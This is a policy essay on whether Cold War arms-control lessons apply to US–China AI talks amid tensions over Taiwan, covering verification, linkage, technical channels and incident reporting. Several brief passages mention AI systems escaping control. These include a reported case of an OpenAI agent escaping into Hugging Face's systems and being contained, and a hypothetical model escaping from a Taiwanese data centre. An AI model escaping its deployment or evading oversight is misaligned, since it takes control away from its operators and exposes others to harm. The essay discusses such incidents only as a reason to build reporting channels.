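SALT negotiators limited missile launchers largely because satellites could count them. Silos take months to dig and do not move. Sullivan (2026), who handled the subject as Biden's national security adviser, explained in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* why this approach will not transfer easily to AI. The table draws mainly on his comparison.

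| | Missiles under SALT | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments and their contractors | In the United States, competing private companies |
| What outsiders can count | Silos, submarines and bombers | Chips and data centres, but not algorithms or what they can do |
| Civilian use | Easy to tell apart from military use | The same model can help a researcher or an attacker |
| Source of the danger | The other state | The other state, terrorists and criminals, or an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend |
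| Knowledge of future capabilities | Fairly good | Poor, with experts far apart on how fast AI will advance |

These differences make a SALT-style treaty unlikely soon. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compared AI to electricity and doubted that governments could ban all its military uses, though they thought governments might restrict particular ones. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is one such restriction. Sullivan reports that even this statement took more than a year to negotiate.

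Because the Senate does not vote on modest agreements, a president could maintain one through a Taiwan crisis that would have ended the chances of a treaty like SALT II. But each government also has less to lose by walking out of a modest agreement. Moscow put up with a good deal in 1972 because it wanted limits on American missile defences, and an exchange of views on AI risk gives Beijing nothing comparable.

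Delaying talks would probably do more harm now than it did during the Cold War. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the opening of SALT by 413 days, and in that time both sides built more missiles of kinds they already understood. In the same period, AI companies would release several generations of models, and officials might return to the talks with an outdated agenda.

Chips are the part of AI most like missiles, because inspectors could count them. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel mentions a proposal under which both countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He warns that Beijing may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise. Taiwan creates a further problem, because the obvious place to count advanced chips is the factory. Inspectors would therefore want records from Taiwanese companies, which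 answer to a government Beijing does not recognise. SALT negotiators did not have this problem, because West Berlin, whose status was also disputed, did not make missiles.

### What people now want from AI talks

Cliff Kupchan of the Center for the National Interest, a Washington think tank, uses the Soviet precedent to argue directly for insulating some issues from other disputes. Kupchan (2026), in *U.S.-China Relations*, argues that trade has steadied relations between Washington and Beijing but is shrinking. China supplied 21% of American goods imports a decade ago and supplies 9% now. As trade declines, he expects the relationship to look more like the US–Soviet one, and he wants leaders to decide in advance which issues are too important to lose, including nuclear weapons and AI. His best evidence is that the United States mined Haiphong harbour two weeks before it signed SALT I.

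Sullivan adds that intense competition makes talks more necessary, since terrorists could use AI against both countries and military AI could start a conflict by accident. His article does not discuss Taiwan. Kupchan discusses it, but mainly as a place where American forces can frustrate Beijing, and he does not explain how AI talks would survive a crisis there.

Some Chinese scholars also favour insulation. Xiao Qian's *Beyond the AI Race* cites Cold War hotlines and arms agreements and recommends separating "the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so this is not an official position. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This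 timing advice is reasonable, but it makes the talks depend a little on American conduct in other areas.

Robert Wright accepts that hostile governments can make narrow deals, but in Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* he argues that staying safe from AI will take close policy coordination, supported by deep economic and scientific ties. If he is right, an AI dialogue might survive a Taiwan crisis and still fail to keep the two countries safe, because the crisis would have cut the ties that the dialogue relied on.

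Other Americans mainly worry that Washington will make concessions on Taiwan in exchange for talks. Michael McCaul, a Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in Taipei in August that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales to the island. According to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026), he also expected Trump to submit the package to Congress soon. Trump had not done so by early November. Glaser and Munk, writing for the German Marshall Fund, add that the delay slows Taiwan's defence build-up, intensifies a dispute there over military spending and makes other American allies in the region doubt Washington.

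This position is compatible with keeping AI talks separate from Taiwan. A government can keep sending its delegation while refusing to make concessions to get the other side to attend. But it has to decide beforehand that it would rather have a meeting canceled than delay weapons, and American officials may find that harder when a summit is near.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, goes further and rejects AI arms control with China altogether. NIPP (2026) predicts that Americans would obey an agreement and Beijing would cheat, as the paper says Moscow did. The Krasnoyarsk radar gives this argument some support. But the Soviet Union also had to destroy 1,846 missiles under the INF treaty while American inspectors watched, so cheating depends partly on what an agreement lets each side check. The argument also hardly applies to talks that restrict nothing.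 R Street, a free-market think tank, recommends such talks in *AI Dialogue with China*. It says Washington should talk but sign nothing, and should treat the Cold War hotline as its model.

Trump has treated arms for Taiwan as something to bargain with. He has not defended this in detail, but an essay in Foreign Affairs (2025) proposed a grand bargain between Washington and Beijing that would include Taiwan. It argued that such a deal could keep tensions over the island from growing into a ruinous war, preserve American access to Chinese markets and free resources for use at home. The argument is serious because a war between nuclear powers would be far worse than a delayed arms sale. But Taiwan would bear much of the risk without being a party to the deal, and Beijing, which will not renounce force, could take the concession and keep its military options.

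Beijing prefers to treat the relationship as a whole. A working group of the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York organisation that runs unofficial talks with China, summed up Beijing's agenda before the May summit as trade, technology and Taiwan, including restraint on arms sales (NCAFP (2026)). In October the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian listed the aims of the next AI talks, including placing AI governance within the broader framework of US–China exchanges (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The account explained this aim as giving China and other countries a full voice and did not mention Taiwan, so it is only slight evidence that Beijing intends to link the AI talks to Taiwan.

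Chinese officials can also reasonably doubt that the Cold War is a good model. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow needed more than a decade after the Cuban crisis to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. Arms control did not bring down the Soviet Union, but the comparison is still unflattering to a Chinese official. Beall's contacts complained first about export controls, which suggests that the dispute over chips may threaten the AI talks more immediately than Taiwan does.

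### Talks can survive a conflict elsewhere

American and Soviet negotiators kept meeting during the October War, the Ogaden War and most of the Soviet war in Afghanistan. All three wars were in third countries, and American and Soviet troops were not fighting each other. But a war over Taiwan could have American and Chinese forces fighting each other on the first day.

The United States and China negotiated while fighting each other in Korea, where armistice talks opened in July 1951 and lasted two years. But those talks were about ending the war. A government losing ships in a war over Taiwan would have little patience for talks on testing AI models, though it might urgently want to explain that a particular cyberattack was an accident.

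Beijing is also more willing than Moscow was to stop talks over other disputes. Soviet leaders sometimes used linkage but more often complained about it. Kimmel notes that Chinese officials pulled back from exchanges after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, and after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The Soviet precedent therefore understates the risk that Beijing would stop AI talks over another dispute.

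The lesson that talks can survive political disputes still holds for ordinary friction over arms sales, visits and military exercises, though the talks may be interrupted. Most of the talks that Beijing has suspended over Taiwan have eventually resumed. The lesson gives no reason to expect that talks would survive a war.

### Linkage fails against a sovereignty claim

Soviet leaders let more people emigrate when they could call it their own decision, but rejected a trade agreement after an American senator announced a quota. Taiwan should be a harder case, because Beijing would be giving up a claim to territory. Washington would lose the AI talks without gaining anything if it threatened to end them unless Beijing renounced force against the island.

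But this lesson protects Beijing better than it protects Washington. The United States does not claim Taiwan, so Beijing can ask for a delay in arms sales that an American president could grant easily. Washington can make few requests about the island that Xi could grant as easily.

Washington could also use chips as linkage by relaxing its export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. That would not touch sovereignty, so this lesson does not predict that it would fail. But the Carnegie Endowment opposes any such trade. It reports that in the 2024 Geneva talks, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also keep export controls out of the AI talks. Both seem right to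 worry about such a trade, because safety promises are hard to verify and China would keep the chips even if it broke its promises.

### The side keener on talks pays for them

When Nixon wanted a summit in 1970, Moscow began to set conditions, much as he had a year earlier. The same bargaining logic applies to AI talks, where the government that wants them less can set conditions, but it is unclear whether that is Washington or Beijing.

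Some evidence suggests that Beijing is keen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that worries about AI escaping human control, has collected Chinese statements of interest in AI governance going back to 2017, including Xi's call in July for measures "to forestall loss of control" (MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026)). Beall's contacts wanted to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. But speeches are easy to make, and a government that trails in a technology has an obvious interest in steering discussion away from competition.

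NIPP and Kimmel both think China is behind in AI, but they disagree about whether this makes Beijing want arms control. NIPP thinks it does, because limits would slow the leader. Kimmel thinks it makes Beijing reluctant, because limits may lock in the weaker side's disadvantage. Kimmel has better evidence. Beijing appears to be building towards nuclear parity before it negotiates, and The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reports that in 2024 China would not discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls. Beijing probably wants the standing that an AI dialogue confers more than it wants to take questions from American experts.

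If so, Washington is the more exposed side when officials meet to discuss technical risks. But the two presidents' summits matter more, and Trump has wanted those for reasons unrelated to AI. The lesson broadly holds, but any concession is likely to be made for the sake of the whole relationship, and a delayed arms package for Taiwan would be hard to trace to the AI talks. Washington can limit what it has to concede by planning safety work that it would do whether or not Beijing took part.

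### Technical channels outlast political ones

The US–Soviet naval meetings on incidents at sea continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, partly because both navies wanted them. Beijing does not seem as committed to such meetings. In 2022 it cancelled the equivalent meeting with the Americans but let trade talks continue. Kimmel recalls that when an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

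Official technical channels have been among the first things Beijing cuts. Unofficial ones may survive better. Kimmel cites a count of 12 continuing dialogues on AI safety between Chinese and Western experts. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that think tanks and universities run an informal network of such meetings. Neither government has to suspend them to send a diplomatic signal, although either can deny visas or warn people not to travel. Xiao reports that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has already become harder.

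The choice of topic may also matter. Kimmel asked 13 people to rate how valuable and how feasible 12 possible topics for a government dialogue were. The seven former American officials who had negotiated with China rated only two topics as more likely than not to make progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other six, who came from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work and had less experience of failed talks, were more hopeful about almost everything. The group was tiny and drawn mostly from Kimmel's own contacts.

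The two groups' combined ratings were highest for nuclear risk and several threats from outsiders, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. These topics suit a hostile relationship because neither government has to admit a fault or reveal a military plan to discuss them. Companies and independent researchers can also cooperate without a meeting. Xiao describes a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and responders contained it with help from an open Chinese model.

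In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes a modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel." A cancelled session would disrupt work that each country does at home less than it would disrupt a joint project. On the evidence so far, the Cold War lesson does not carry over to official US–China channels, but technical work that needs no official meeting has a fair chance of continuing.

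### Ambiguous wording can set a dispute aside

The Shanghai Communiqué let Washington and Beijing cooperate for years while they disagreed about Taiwan. The AI dialogue already has some ambiguity of its own. According to the texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue and promised one "in November". The two governments have not needed to agree on a name. A meeting before November would have satisfied the American wording, which may spare both governments some embarrassment.

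Vague wording would be dangerous in the incident channel. If Washington considers an escaped AI agent a reportable incident and Beijing does not, the two governments will interpret silence differently. Yuyuan Tantian recognised this in its account of the November agenda, calling for agreement on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should follow if a government failed to report.

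Kimmel warns twice about shared vocabulary. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which can mean protecting users or protecting China's own industry from foreigners. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping its companies. The agreement did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

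This lesson carries over well if negotiators do as the ambassadors did in Berlin and leave status vague while making procedures exact. Negotiators could define reportable incidents by the damage done or the systems affected, without listing countries or territories. That would not solve every case. If a model escaped from a data centre in Taiwan, Washington might want Taiwan's experts on the call, and Beijing would probably insist that they were not representing a government.

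### An arms notice a week before an AI meeting

If Washington formally notified Congress of the $14 billion package seven days before a scheduled AI meeting, the meeting would fall within the 30 days Congress normally has to block such a sale. Beijing could still hope to change the outcome at that point, and attending on schedule might look like consent to the sale.

The closest recent comparison is the $11 billion Taiwan arms package of December 2025, which did not end the trade truce. *During Taiwan Visit, Rep. McCaul Says He's 'Confident'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that China responded with large military exercises around Taiwan. However, China had no AI dialogue to suspend at the time.

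| Lesson | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks survive a conflict elsewhere | The AI meeting takes place on time or within a few months | The two presidents meet again and the AI talks still do not resume |
| Linkage fails against a sovereignty claim | Beijing refuses to accept the sale in return for an American offer on AI | Beijing drops its objection after such an offer |
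| The keener side pays | If Washington asks for a new date, it slows or shrinks later arms sales | Washington asks, gets a date and sends the rest of the weapons on schedule |
| Technical channels outlast political ones | Specialists and incident contacts carry on after senior officials cancel | Beijing cancels the specialists and keeps the senior meeting |
| Ambiguous wording sets the dispute aside | Both governments blame scheduling or give no reason | Beijing says the AI dialogue depends on American respect for its position on Taiwan |

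Beijing would most likely postpone the AI meeting, hold exercises, sanction some companies and continue to discuss tariffs. If a summit were due within weeks, a short delay or no delay would be more likely, because Xi would also have something to lose.

One episode would not settle much. If the meeting went ahead, Beijing might have valued AI safety or wanted a chance to complain about chip controls. If Beijing postponed it, the real reason could be the new controls announced in November. Observers would learn more from what else Beijing cut in the same week. If He Lifeng still discussed tariffs with Bessent but left AI off the agenda, then making the AI dialogue part of the trade talks would not have protected it.

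Washington could instead notify Congress the day after the AI meeting. This would protect that session and honour Xiao's request about timing, but the next session would still be at risk. If American officials started scheduling every arms notice around the AI talks, Beijing would gain some influence over arms sales without making a threat. Discussing the date with Beijing beforehand would also strain Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan.

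### If China blockaded Taiwan

In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would stop trade from reaching Taiwan. Beijing might call it a customs inspection, which would let other governments avoid treating it as an act of war. Kennedy similarly called his 1962 naval blockade of Cuba a "quarantine".

Beijing would decide whether to stop the AI talks after an American arms sale to Taiwan, but Washington would probably make that decision after a Chinese blockade. American presidents shelved talks or treaties over the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, where the United States had far less at stake. Members of Congress would ask why American officials were negotiating with a government that was trying to starve Taiwan into submission, and the president would need an answer within days. Beijing might want the AI talks to continue, as a sign that life was going on normally.

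Each of the five lessons would apply differently during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. American and Chinese warships might face each other directly, so the record of talks surviving wars in third countries would offer little guidance. An American threat to end the AI dialogue would not persuade Beijing to lift the blockade, because Beijing values the dialogue far less than Taiwan. Neither side would give up much to keep meeting. Ambiguous wording might still help the two governments step back from the blockade, but it could hardly make a routine AI session look harmless. If officials nonetheless held a regular session in the first month, this assessment would be too pessimistic, and the case for keeping AI talks separate from Taiwan would be much stronger than the Cold War record suggests.

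Holding the AI talks in a trade setting would become a handicap if China blockaded Taiwan. Bessent leads the AI dialogue, and his department also runs American financial sanctions, so he would be preparing measures against Chinese banks while He Lifeng prepared to resist them. A blockade would also cut off most of the world's supply of new advanced chips. Some officials in both capitals would then see AI as part of the fight, and might suspect that any proposal for restraint was meant to preserve the other side's advantage.

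The incident channel would matter more than ever, but it could fail as the military telephone line did in 2023. The 1963 hotline avoided part of this problem by carrying written messages, which operators received whether or not their leaders wanted to talk. An AI channel built the same way could deliver a warning to a government that had refused to answer the phone, but it could not ensure that the government believed the warning.
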